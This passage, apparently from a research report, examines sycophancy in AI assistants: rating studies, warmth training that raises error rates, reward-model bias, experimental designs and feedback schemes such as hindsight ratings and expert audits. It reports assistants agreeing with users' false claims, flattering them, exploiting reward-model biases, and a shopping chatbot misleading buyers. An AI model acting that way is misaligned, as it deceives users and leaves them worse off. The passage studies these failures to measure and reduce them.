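If this is negative, there is no penalty. In the saver's case, λ is 0.6 at any τ, which lowers the wrong answer's score to 0.4 and leaves the assistant correct 80 per cent of the time. They prove that this is the smallest correction that works, in that it gives the assistant closest to the result of uncorrected training among all those that agree with false claims no more often than the starting model. The correction only stops training from making the problem worse, so the saver would still get the wrong answer one time in five.

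The developer also has to know which claims are false, because penalising all agreement would penalise an assistant for confirming a correct figure of £20,000. In practice, a developer would probably apply the penalty to questions with known answers and hope that the assistant behaves the same way on other questions. Agreement is also hard to detect, because an answer can endorse a claim by omission. An assistant trained against an imperfect detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

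No training experiment accompanies the proof, but there is some evidence that similar penalties work. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model fitted to the preferences of an AI judge that followed Anthropic's written principles for Claude. Those principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, but the reward model still learned to reward it. Replacing that reward with a penalty made the trained models less sensitive to users' opinions.

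Attempts to remove a reward model's bias towards agreeing with users by altering its internal activity have had mixed results. *One Bias After Another* (2026) measured how often open reward models that favoured the right answer switched when a user suggested a wrong one, and found rates from 12 to 87 per cent, depending on the model and the test. Removing the part of the internal activity associated with agreement cut one model's rate from 36.5 to 16 per cent on one test, but raised another's from 76 to 89 per cent on mathematics questions.

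Fixing one bias can also push training towards another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites research in which a model trained to exploit a reward model's bias towards either long answers or sycophantic ones became both wordier and more sycophantic. Reward models can score a confident wrong answer above a hedged right one, so if agreeing with users no longer raises an assistant's score, the assistant might raise it by sounding confident instead.

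### What human preferences reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) carried out the first large study of sycophancy, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all now long out of date, and found that all five were sycophantic. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions.

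To test whether human preferences could be responsible, the researchers had GPT-4 label 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, in 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data. They then estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which answer people preferred. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. No feature changed that likelihood by more than about six percentage points, but optimisation can enlarge a modest bias like this.

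The reward model used to train Claude 2 had a similar weakness. It scored a persuasive sycophantic answer higher than a bare correction of a user's misconception 95 per cent of the time. Polish must explain some of that, since the sycophantic answers were the best of 4,096 drafts and the bare corrections gave no details. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45 per cent of the time. The saver's two flat sentences about the £20,000 limit might have lost for the same reason as the bare corrections.

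As Anthropic trained Claude 2 against this reward model, two kinds of sycophancy increased: tailoring feedback to what the user liked and repeating the user's mistakes. But when Anthropic instead used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers repeated the user's mistakes less often. Sycophancy was already present before reinforcement learning began, so approval can't be its only source.

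Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with the user is often right, so a study that counts all agreement as sycophancy will exaggerate the problem. They graded answers in three datasets of human preferences by how much each answer validated the user.

| Source of preferences | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable |
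|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena voters | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment, annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often largest where the user's claim was sound, so much of it may have been justified. But on unsound claims about morals or relationships, the more agreeable answer still led by 23 points on Chatbot Arena, though it trailed by 2 points in Community Alignment. The preference appears to depend a good deal on who the raters are and what they think their job is.

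Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data don't support the simple claim that people generally prefer flattery and so teach it to models. However, they did not train models on the data, and a weak average preference isn't very reassuring when training magnifies small differences. They acknowledge that a reward model could learn to reward agreement in general from examples where agreement was deserved. Some reward models seem to avoid this, such as the one at Anthropic that showed no clear preference for answers that could distort a user's beliefs, but OpenAI's April 2025 update suggests that others may not.

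### When an AI does the rating

Developers increasingly use an AI model to judge answers, which Shapira and colleagues see as a possible way to avoid inheriting people's biases. Whether this works depends on what the judge rewards. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write marking guides for admirable qualities such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The guide for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate" users' views, and the one for social harmony rewarded answers that avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong.

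The team then trained some copies of a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed these guides, and others with guides that favoured the opposite qualities. The first group more often agreed inappropriately, and the gap widened from 0.3 percentage points after 10 training steps to 1.1 after 250, 1.7 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000. The final gap for supportiveness was 6 points.

The researchers had searched for qualities likely to cause trouble, and a random selection of qualities produced gaps in both directions, so the experiment can't show how often developers make this mistake. It does match the theory in that a slight bias in the judge kept growing as long as training continued.

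Training had a small effect compared with placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before her question. Across 14 finished models, the profile alone raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini.

### Does warmth itself cost accuracy?

Approval training could make an assistant warmer as well as more agreeable. Testing the effect of warmth alone requires leaving out the ratings, so Ibrahim and colleagues trained five models on answers rewritten to be warmer with the facts unchanged. The models were Mistral Small, Qwen 2.5, GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama 3.1.

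Training models to be warmer raised their error rates by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The original models were wrong between 4 and 35 per cent of the time, so this was a relative increase of about 60 per cent. The gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief and 11.9 when they expressed sadness, but shrank to 5.2 when they expressed admiration for the model.

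The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example. When asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina, an original model replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said many people believe he escaped.

The study's abstract gives a much larger figure, an increase of "+10 to +30 percentage points". The detailed results in the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, help explain the difference. The table shows how many percentage points higher each warm model's error rate was than its original's.

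| Model | Plain question | User is sad | User is sad and states a false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 0.3 | 13.0 | 15.1 |
| Llama 70B | 4.8 | 11.5 | 10.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Mistral Small | 15.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |
| Qwen 32B | 9.7 | 20.8 | 27.5 |

The researchers tested 18 such conditions for each model, and the gap was 10 points or more in about a third of the combinations, mostly with Mistral Small and Qwen. The abstract's range therefore describes the worse results, while 7.43 is the better figure for a plain question. Sadness greatly widened the gap for three models but narrowed it for GPT-4o and Mistral Small.

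A smaller part of the increase may arise because the researchers left refusals out of the medical results. The original Llama 70B refused 633 times on these questions and the warm version only 50, so some of the warm model's errors may be answers to questions that the original declined.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from a drop for the smallest model on one test. The harm therefore wasn't simply a loss of knowledge, and a developer who relied on standard tests could easily miss it, as with Naveed and Fain's personas.

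### Warmth or retraining?

Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained models on the cold rewrites for comparison. Depending on the condition, these models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Telling the original models to be warm, without retraining them, also tended to reduce accuracy, though less than training them to be warm did, and not in every case.

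Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that a fair comparison needs a version trained on the original answers with no change of tone. They trained such versions of three models of about 8 billion parameters, using a larger selection of conversations from the same public collection. These versions often did as badly as the warm ones or worse. On a test of common misconceptions, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 74 to 65 per cent with either kind of training. On mathematics, the DeepSeek model's accuracy fell from 82 to 55 per cent with unchanged answers and to 59 per cent with warm ones.

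This objection is serious, but it doesn't explain the cold models' results. If training on the conversations themselves did the harm, training on cold rewrites of them should have done harm too, unless making the answers direct also improved them. The two teams' experiments also differed in other ways. Shi and colleagues used nearly ten times as many conversations and only small models, which may suffer more from retraining. They also tested misconceptions and medical knowledge with multiple-choice questions, while Ibrahim and colleagues had the models answer in their own words, which leaves more room to soften a correction. Training the larger models on unchanged answers, then testing them in open conversation, would help settle the question.

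### Can a model be both warm and accurate?

Warmth and accuracy are compatible, since good doctors and teachers correct people warmly every day. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models pick up the link between warmth and inaccuracy from people. In human writing, kindness often goes with white lies and softened truths, so a model trained to sound kind may learn those too. Human raters may strengthen the link by rewarding warmth over correctness. The rewritten answers kept their facts, which supports this view, because the models seem to have learned a habit that the new data did not directly teach.

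Some of the tension between likeability and accuracy may remain even if better training removes the errors that come with a warm tone. A user who wants to hear that she is right will be disappointed by a correction, however gently the assistant words it.

Several teams have tried to separate the two. Shi and colleagues trained models to vary their tone with the task: direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, firm when a user presses a false claim, and warm when a user needs emotional support. They compared these with models trained to be warm about everything, using the same 4,803 questions. The table shows scores on a test of whether a model stays honest about what it believes when under pressure.

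| Model | Before training | Always warm | Tone varies with the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.42 |
| Qwen | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

Training for constant warmth only slightly reduced accuracy on tests of factual knowledge but made all three models less honest, which fits poorly with the paper's title. Models trained to vary their tone stayed more honest but nearly always ranked below the constantly warm models on independent measures of empathy. The Llama model trained to vary its tone also got worse at coding. It resisted sycophancy more often than before, but still on only about 10 per cent of the test items. In a single preliminary run that used reinforcement learning to reward empathy directly, the model became more empathetic but less honest and worse at recalling facts.

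Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, had more success training models on conversations in which a disagreeable user gets warm, calming replies. These models stayed warm and complied with fewer harmful requests than models given ordinary warmth training. Cheung and Yang didn't test whether the models also corrected factual errors, but examples of warm disagreement are close to one of the two remedies Ibrahim and colleagues suggest. The other is to reward warmth and accuracy together.

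Instructing a trained assistant to be accurate can make it too cold. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight models on 390 conversations that invited sycophancy and 110 in which the user deserved some validation. Without special instructions, the models were often sycophantic but seldom cold. An instruction to stick to the facts reduced sycophancy in all eight, but it also made seven of them withhold warranted validation significantly more often. On a smaller set of conversations, an instruction that explicitly allowed warmth still had this side effect in two of the four models tested.

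## How can one measure how much of a rating comes from liking?

The liking weight of 1 and the accuracy weight of 2 in the earlier examples were invented, but an experiment could measure the real ones. Researchers would write answers that vary independently in pleasantness and accuracy, then give each rater one version at random.

### Four versions of one answer

Suppose someone asks how much a person can pay into ISAs this year, without suggesting a figure. Researchers write a warm opening and a plain one, then a correct statement and one with a planted error. They pair each opening with each statement to make four replies.

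| | Correct | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | It's great that you're checking this before you pay anything in! You can pay in up to £20,000 this tax year. | It's great that you're checking this before you pay anything in! You can pay in up to £25,000 this tax year. |
| Plain | The question is how much one person can pay in altogether. You can pay in up to £20,000 this tax year. | The question is how much one person can pay in altogether. You can pay in up to £25,000 this tax year. |

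The researchers do this for many questions, including some whose answers raters can check, such as short sums. But sums differ from tax questions in more than how easily raters can check them. A better comparison would use the same questions for all raters and show half of them an official page with the right figure beside the answer.

The means below are invented ratings on a seven-point scale.

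| Version | Checkable task | Uncheckable task |
|---|---|---|
| Warm, correct | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| Warm, wrong | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Plain, correct | 5.4 | 5.2 |
| Plain, wrong | 3.6 | 5.0 |

The effect of tone is the difference in ratings between warm and plain answers that are equally accurate. On the checkable task it is 0.6 points for both correct answers (6.0 − 5.4) and wrong ones (4.2 − 3.6). The effect of accuracy is the difference in ratings between correct and wrong answers in the same tone, which is 1.8 points on that task. On the uncheckable task, a warm tone adds 0.7 points and accuracy adds only 0.2. Raters therefore score the plain correct answer 1.2 points higher than the warm wrong one when they can check, but 0.5 points lower when they can't.

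In the rating equation, the accuracy effect is wQ × c, where wQ is how much raters care about accuracy and c is the share of the accuracy difference they see. The experiment measures only the product, so it can't give wQ or c separately. If raters see the whole difference on the checkable task, c is 1 there and wQ is 1.8. If they care just as much about accuracy on the other task, c is 0.2 ÷ 1.8 there, or about 0.11.

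The ratio of tone to accuracy within one task is not very informative, because a more gushing opening or a more trivial error would change it. The change in the accuracy effect from one task to the other is more informative, as long as the errors are equally serious. Showing an official page to half the raters guarantees this, because both halves judge identical errors.

### How many ratings it takes

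The usual formula for comparing two averages is:

ratings per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ difference)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). With a standard deviation of 1.5 and a difference of 0.2, the formula gives 2 × 7.84 × 56.25, or 882 ratings of correct answers and 882 of wrong ones, about 1,760 in total. Each of the four versions therefore needs 441 ratings. The same ratings also measure the effect of tone. Detecting the 1.8-point effect on the checkable task would take only about 22 ratings in total.

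Even with 1,760 ratings, the margin of error is about 0.14 either way, so if the estimate is 0.2, the true value could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34. Testing whether a warm tone hides errors takes more ratings. If warmth hides errors, the ratings gap between correct and wrong answers should be narrower for warm answers than for plain ones, and detecting a narrowing of 0.2 would take about 7,060 ratings.

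An effect of 0.2 points, or 0.13 standard deviations here, is realistic. Before Warren and colleagues told participants the truth, a correct answer raised their trust by 0.08 standard deviations and their ratings of accuracy by 0.16. A study with 200 ratings would miss an effect of 0.13 about five times in six, so finding no effect would be only weak evidence that users don't notice errors.

The formula assumes that every rating comes from a different person. Asking each person to rate answers to several questions would be more efficient, because it cancels out differences in how generous people are. But extra raters can't make up for too few questions. Warren and colleagues used one question per topic, so any difference between physics and medicine could come from the particular mistake used for each topic rather than from the topic itself.

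### Why agreement needs its own comparison

The question in the ISA example contains no guess, so neither answer can win points by agreeing with the user.

Agreement is also distinct from tone. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, affirming the user raised ratings of quality by 0.62 points on a seven-point scale when the style was neutral. A warm style raised the rating of a critical reply by 0.32, which could be due to chance. Affirmation and warmth together raised the rating by 0.55, slightly less than affirmation alone. If the experiment had only changed both at once, it would have shown the 0.55 but not how much came from each. Instructions to a chatbot often change both. When Conlon and Schwardmann told theirs to be more sycophantic, agreement and flattery rose in every task.

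In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2025) varied an assistant's opinion separately from its personality. A thousand people in the UK each discussed a topic such as space exploration with a model that took one side and was either extroverted or introverted. Participants rated the extroverted version 0.39 points warmer on a five-point scale, but no more competent or trustworthy. They rated a model that shared their opinion as warmer, more competent and more trustworthy. The topics were matters of opinion, so the study couldn't test accuracy.

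Researchers could separate agreement from accuracy on a factual question by first asking people for their own guess. Someone who guesses £25,000 would then receive one of three answers at random.

| Answer | Accurate? | Agrees with her? |
|---|---|---|
| £20,000 | Yes | No |
| £25,000 | No | Yes |
| £30,000 | No | No |

The difference between her ratings of the £20,000 and £30,000 answers is the effect of accuracy, since both answers contradict her by the same amount. The difference between her ratings of the £25,000 and £30,000 answers is the effect of agreement, since both are wrong. Writing each of the three answers in two tones makes six versions.

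### Keeping everything else the same

Warm answers tend to be longer, and Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, found that people perceived longer answers as more factual and informative. The two openings in the ISA example therefore have eleven words each. A study can instead treat length as a separate factor, with a short and a long form of every version.

Confidence is harder to keep equal between the two tones. It helps to state the fact in the same sentence in both versions, so that it is hedged equally. But *The Bots of Persuasion* (2026) suggests that an optimistic tone may itself convey confidence. Researchers should therefore ask separate raters how confident each version sounds, and rewrite any pair whose ratings differ.

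An AI model that rewrites answers in a new tone will probably change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) noticed in *RATE* that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever it was asked to change. If raters prefer the warm rewrite of a plain answer, the reason may be the corrected spelling rather than the warmth. *RATE* therefore rewrites the answer twice, from plain to warm and back to plain, and compares the two rewrites, since both have lost their typos. This works if the model makes the same unintended changes in both directions and those changes add the same amount to the score in either tone. Reber and colleagues developed the method to test reward models, but it should work for human raters too.

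An expert should then confirm that each wrong version contains the planted error and no other. To check tone, researchers can use a simple test from *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026), in which separate participants saw two answers side by side and picked the one that better matched a given personality. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) measures uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement separately, so it could show whether a warm version also seems more agreeable.

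These checks often find differences in tone. Bo and colleagues tried to control the tone of their two chatbots, but a sentiment classifier still scored the less sycophantic one as less positive and more negative. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), neutral answers seemed warmer when the researchers tailored them to the user. Some of this difference is unavoidable because agreement itself sounds warm.

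Researchers should also check whether raters liked the warm version more. In the American part of *CompanionSim* (2026), people found chatbots slightly less likeable when researchers had instructed the chatbots to behave like companions. If a friendly style puts raters off, an experiment may find that tone has almost no effect on ratings even though liking strongly affects them.

### Planting errors without misleading people

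Planting errors means deliberately telling people something false, so researchers should do it only with test panels whose members have agreed to take part in research, never with customers who may act on the answer. Eder and colleagues chose low-stakes topics, explained the study's purpose afterwards and let people withdraw. The explanation should also include the right answer. Warren and colleagues showed the right answer on a screen soon after the ratings, but one of their wrong answers was a dangerously high dose of a blood-pressure drug, and anyone who closed the survey early might have left believing it. For the same reason, the ISA question is a poor choice for British savers. A question about the year a bridge opened would be better.

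The drawback of harmless questions is that people probably care less about accuracy when nothing depends on it. Researchers can partly correct for this by paying participants for right answers, as Yazan and colleagues did. Yazan and colleagues also asked their chatbot the same question repeatedly until it had given both a right and a wrong answer. Errors collected this way are more like those users encounter than invented ones are. A company that wants data from its real users could vary only the tone and keep every answer as accurate as it can.

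### What experiments have found so far

Three experiments varied something close to accuracy separately from style. The study by Yazan and colleagues is closest to the four-version design, but it recorded whether people accepted an answer rather than how they rated it. Wu and Aji planted errors in answers and separately varied the answers' length rather than their tone. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) told a chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and had 58 people try all nine combinations.

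| Experiment | Outcome | Effect of style | Effect of accuracy or competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadambi and colleagues | Trust, out of 7 | 0.6 (warmth) | 2.3 |
| Kadambi and colleagues | Usefulness, out of 7 | 0.5 (warmth) | 3.0 |
| Yazan and colleagues | Odds of accepting the answer | × 1.6 (warmth) | × 3.1 |
| Wu and Aji, crowdworkers | Elo points | 105 (double length) | 50 |
| Wu and Aji, experts | Elo points | 97 (double length) | 234 |

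Elo points come from chess rankings, and a lead of 100 means winning about 64 per cent of contests. The figures for Wu and Aji compare correct answers with those containing several major errors, averaged over both lengths. Crowdworkers and experts rewarded length about equally, but errors lowered an answer's rating nearly five times as much among the experts. The pattern is close to that in the worked example, except that the raters' ability to spot errors changes instead of the task. The experts judged only 200 pairs, so their figures are rough. Their advantage also came from a good education rather than specialist knowledge, and some of the errors were blatant, such as advice to relieve stress by drinking ten cups of coffee a day.

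The large effects of competence in the study by Kadambi and colleagues mostly reflect how bad the least competent chatbot was. Going from minimal to medium competence raised trust by 1.97 points, while going from medium to maximal added only 0.34. The effect of warmth also levelled off after the medium setting. A developer choosing between two good versions of an assistant should therefore expect the better one to gain much less than the full 2.3 points. The participants were mostly students, and the researchers varied how capable the chatbot seemed rather than planting specific errors.

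In the study by Yazan and colleagues, the effect of warmth across all answers could be due to chance. The estimated effect of accuracy may be too low, because the analysis adjusted for how hard participants thought the question was for the chatbot. Participants judged this difficulty after seeing the chatbot's answer, so a suspicious answer could have influenced their judgment. They could also search the web, so they could check answers more easily than someone who just reads an answer and rates it.

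None of the three varied tone, accuracy and checkability together while collecting ratings, so they can't supply values for wL and wQ.

### Using ratings that already exist

A cheaper method applies regression to existing ratings to estimate how much each feature of an answer contributes to its rating, as voting sites do when they adjust for style. This method requires no planted errors and can use questions that users really asked.

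Features of an answer occur together, which makes their effects on ratings hard to separate. Suppose a warm tone adds 0.6 points to a rating and accuracy adds 1.8, as on the checkable task, and a better model writes most of the warm answers. If 80 per cent of warm answers and 50 per cent of plain ones are correct, the warm answers average 5.64 and the plain ones 4.50. Comparing these averages would credit tone with 1.14 points, nearly twice its real effect. If the percentages were reversed, as they might be when training for warmth has made a model less accurate, the gap would shrink to 0.06 and tone would seem to have almost no effect.

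Recording whether each answer was correct would show how much of a rating comes from liking, but rating datasets seldom include this information. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people of answers from 21 models. They counted numbers and capitalised words as a stand-in for factual content, but this count was almost unrelated to how factual the participants found an answer.

They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one. After this adjustment, answers that were one standard deviation longer were rated 5.56 points higher on average, on a 100-point scale. Later in the conversations, when people rated two answers from the same model, the difference was 1.84 points. Later turns may differ in other ways, but because the estimate fell by two thirds when the comparison changed, it is a poor substitute for one from a randomised experiment.

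### Results that would count against the thesis

If users rate assistants on likeability because they can't judge accuracy, accuracy should affect ratings much less on tasks they can't check. If wrong answers lost 1.8 points on both checkable and uncheckable tasks, that would be strong evidence against this explanation. It would mean that raters notice errors even when they can't check the answers, and that developers could trust ratings of tax advice about as much as ratings of sums. The researchers would first have to rule out that participants had looked up the answers, or that clumsy editing had made the errors obvious.

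An accuracy effect of only 0.2 on both tasks would also count against the thesis if the errors were serious and raters had noticed them. It would suggest that raters were indifferent to accuracy, and better checking wouldn't change that. If tone and agreement both had effects near zero on tasks that raters can't check, the ratings would depend on something else, such as length or confidence.

It will be harder to learn whether liking affects ratings more when users can't check accuracy than when they can, or equally in both cases. If it affects them more, tone should have a larger effect on uncheckable tasks, as in the worked example, where the effect rises from 0.6 to 0.7. Detecting a rise that small would take about 28,000 ratings.

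## What feedback would reward accuracy that users cannot see?

A developer whose users barely notice errors still needs a way to reward correct answers. It can raise checkability by helping users better tell right answers from wrong ones, or it can have someone else judge accuracy. The designs below run roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

### Asking separate questions

A developer could replace the single thumbs-up with three questions: "Was it pleasant?", "Was it right?" and "How do you know?" The second needs a "can't tell" option, and the third could offer choices such as "I ran it", "I checked a source" and "It sounded right". The saver with the ISA question might rate the cheerful answer as pleasant and right, then choose "It sounded right" as her reason. The developer could then keep her rating of its tone and give little weight to her rating of its accuracy.

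*Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026) warns that the button labels "Like" and "Helpful" could steer users towards judging appearance or their own benefit, and suggests neutral wording such as "Give positive feedback".

Users can keep some judgements separate, as they did when they rated a sycophantic assistant higher for emotional support but not for practical advice. The halo effect limits this separation. When Kadambi and colleagues raised a chatbot's competence from minimal to medium, its warmth ratings rose by 1.1 points, compared with 1.75 points when they raised its warmth by one step. A pleasantness score would therefore still depend a good deal on competence.

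Asking raters a separate question about accuracy also doesn't give them knowledge they lack. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, the researchers counted fewer factual errors in cautiously worded answers than in ordinary ones, partly because the cautious answers were shorter, but crowdworkers thought the cautious answers contained more. A developer who trained an assistant on replies to "Was it right?" could end up teaching it to sound confident.

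Asking users "How do you know?" helps to sort these replies, but a user who says "I checked a source" can still be wrong. In one of the two studies in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), people researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

Separate questions work best when the user has tested the answer, for example by running the code. Each extra question will also discourage some people from replying, so a developer might ask a small random sample of users all three and show everyone else only the button.

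### Paying raters to be right

A user gains nothing by rating carefully, but a company can pay hired raters a bonus for accuracy. It can identify accurate raters by hiding questions with known answers among the ordinary ones. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that these questions need clear answers and must look like the others. In a test with 90 raters, those who got every hidden question right also did better on the ordinary questions, and the difference was larger than with obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option".

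This shows that hidden questions can identify careful raters, but not that a bonus makes raters careful. Liu and colleagues also use a mathematical model to explain why adding hidden questions has a limited effect. With more questions, luck matters less, so a rater can safely do just enough work to score above the pass mark. The variance in who earns the bonus shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of hidden questions, so quadrupling n cuts it by a little more than half.

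They chose hidden questions where a reward model was most certain which answer people would prefer. That would be risky here because a reward model may be certain that people prefer agreement, and the company would then pay raters for sharing the model's bias. Hidden questions whose answers contain planted errors would be safer.

Bonuses for accuracy have helped little in direct tests. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check sentences written by Google's Gemini, and offered some of them double pay for getting at least 80 per cent right. On the hardest sentences, accuracy was 67.3 per cent without the bonus and 68.9 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the sentences that an AI checker had got wrong, accuracy was 61.4 per cent without the bonus and 67.1 per cent with it, a difference that was only just statistically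 significant.

Recchia and colleagues found no significant effect either. However, their £6 bonus, which nobody earned, depended on whether an AI that imitated a participant's questioning became more accurate, rather than on the participant's own answers.

A bonus for raters, like shared pay among colleagues, raises the accuracy weight, wQ, which has little effect while checkability, c, is near zero. The bonus can also raise c if raters respond by looking things up. Bonuses should therefore help raters judge facts that anyone can find with some patience, but do little to help them judge a legal opinion.

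### Asking again later

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot assures her that a certain set has it, and she buys the set and gives the chatbot five stars. When she gets the set home, she finds that it doesn't have 8K resolution.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained two copies of a small Llama model to advise shoppers. One copy learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from *hindsight* ratings, given after the rater had seen how the purchase turned out. During training, a larger AI model simulated the shoppers and the outcomes of their purchases, and gave the ratings.

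The researchers then had 200 people shop with one copy or the other. Participants asked about the products, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers next learned whether the product met their needs, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could return the product, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
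|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The benefit was −1 for an unsuitable product and 0 for buying nothing. For a suitable product, it was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have judged the copies about equally good, although shoppers who used the first copy were on average worse off than if they had bought nothing.

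Simulated outcomes save months of waiting. They also remove the reward for raising false hopes, because the model predicts the outcome without relying on the assistant's claims. But simulation can't supply knowledge that the model lacks. The shopping chatbot misled people about product features it had been given in full. In the saver's case, if the model simulating her future also used £25,000 as the ISA allowance, it would predict that her plan goes well.

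The benefits of training on hindsight partly carried over to other tasks. On a standard set of hallucination tests, the copy trained on hindsight averaged 0.50 and the other copy 0.43. Their scores were closer on a sycophancy test, where lower is better, with 0.667 for the hindsight copy and 0.700 for the other.

With real users, the developer has to ask for feedback once they probably know the result, which may be a minute later for code and after the meal for a recipe. Some Claude users later regretted sending messages it had written, so people can evidently change their minds when they learn more.

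Delaying the rating doesn't help when the user never learns the truth. The saver may not hear from the tax authority for a year, or may never hear at all. Even in the shopping study, people who didn't buy anything learned nothing new before their second rating. Other users see a bad result and blame themselves, as several students who used the sycophantic coding assistant did.

The people who reply may also be unrepresentative, since users who had a bad outcome may have stopped using the assistant. Suppose 80 out of 100 users had a good outcome. If half of them answer a follow-up question but only a quarter of the other 20 do, 40 of the 45 replies will be favourable. The assistant's success rate would appear to be 89 per cent instead of 80.

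### Raters with no stake in the user's opinion

A user who believes the allowance is £25,000 has a reason to rate an answer that corrects this figure below one that accepts it, which a stranger rating the same answers does not have, especially if the developer first deletes the user's figure from the question. This fits the finding that impression management works better on the interviewer it targets than on an onlooker.

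*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gives an example of such a rating. Two people separately judged models' replies to personal disputes, without knowing which model had written them. They used written criteria to decide whether each reply validated the user, avoided direct disagreement and accepted the user's framing. The researchers used these judgements to check the scores of an AI judge, which is cheaper to run on thousands of replies.

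Users' ratings of respect and satisfaction differed by persona in the discussion study. In Naveed and Fain's email study, an AI grader that didn't know which persona had helped gave grades with no detectable difference between personas. The two studies had different tasks and participants, but they suggest that people in a conversation react to things that don't affect the quality of the work.

An outsider is detached but not necessarily well informed, as with the crowdworkers who missed errors in assertive answers. An outsider may also know too little about the user's life to judge whether the advice suits her, and the user may not want a stranger reading about her marriage. Companies could ask for volunteers or have people write realistic conversations. Using outsiders suits quarrels, business ideas and feedback on writing, where the user's wish to be right is a bigger problem than a lack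 of expertise.

### Audit samples

For tax, law and medicine, a company needs experts to judge whether answers are accurate. It can't afford to have them check everything, so it gives them an *audit sample*, a random subset of rated answers. The sample must include answers that users liked, because a company that investigates only thumbs-down ratings will miss the errors that pleased people.

Suppose a company compares two models. Users rate 90 per cent of model A's answers as correct and 84 per cent of model B's. Experts then check a random sample of each model's answers.

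| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that users call correct | 90% | 84% |
| How far users are too generous | 18 points | 6 points |
| Corrected accuracy | 72% | 78% |

Suppose users prefer assistant A to assistant B by 6 points, but B is more accurate by 6 points. This would happen if A were more charming and so users missed more of its errors.

The number of audits depends on how much the gap between expert and user varies from one answer to the next. If 1 means "correct" and 0 means "wrong", the expert's verdict minus the user's is −1 when the user approved a wrong answer, 1 when she rejected a right one, and 0 when they agree. A standard deviation of 0.5 means that they disagree on a little over a quarter of answers. The formula for comparing two averages then gives:

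2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 ÷ 0.06)² ≈ 1,100 audits per model

The 2,200 audits would give an 80 per cent chance of confirming a 6-point difference, assuming the company has so many ordinary ratings that random variation hardly affects them. At ten minutes each, the audits would take experts about 370 hours. Confirming a 3-point difference would take four times as many audits.

Surprisingly, the company would do better here to ignore the users. The experts' verdicts alone have a standard deviation of about 0.43, so comparing them directly takes only about 810 audits per model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) sets out a more flexible correction, taken from a general statistical method for combining cheap predictions with a small checked sample. It gives the cheap ratings a weight, λ:

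corrected accuracy = experts' figure in the sample + λ × (users' figure overall − users' figure in the sample)

At λ = 1 this is the correction in the table, and at λ = 0 it ignores the users' ratings. In this example the best value is about 0.2, which reduces the number of audits to about 790. So millions of ratings would save the company about 20 audits per model.

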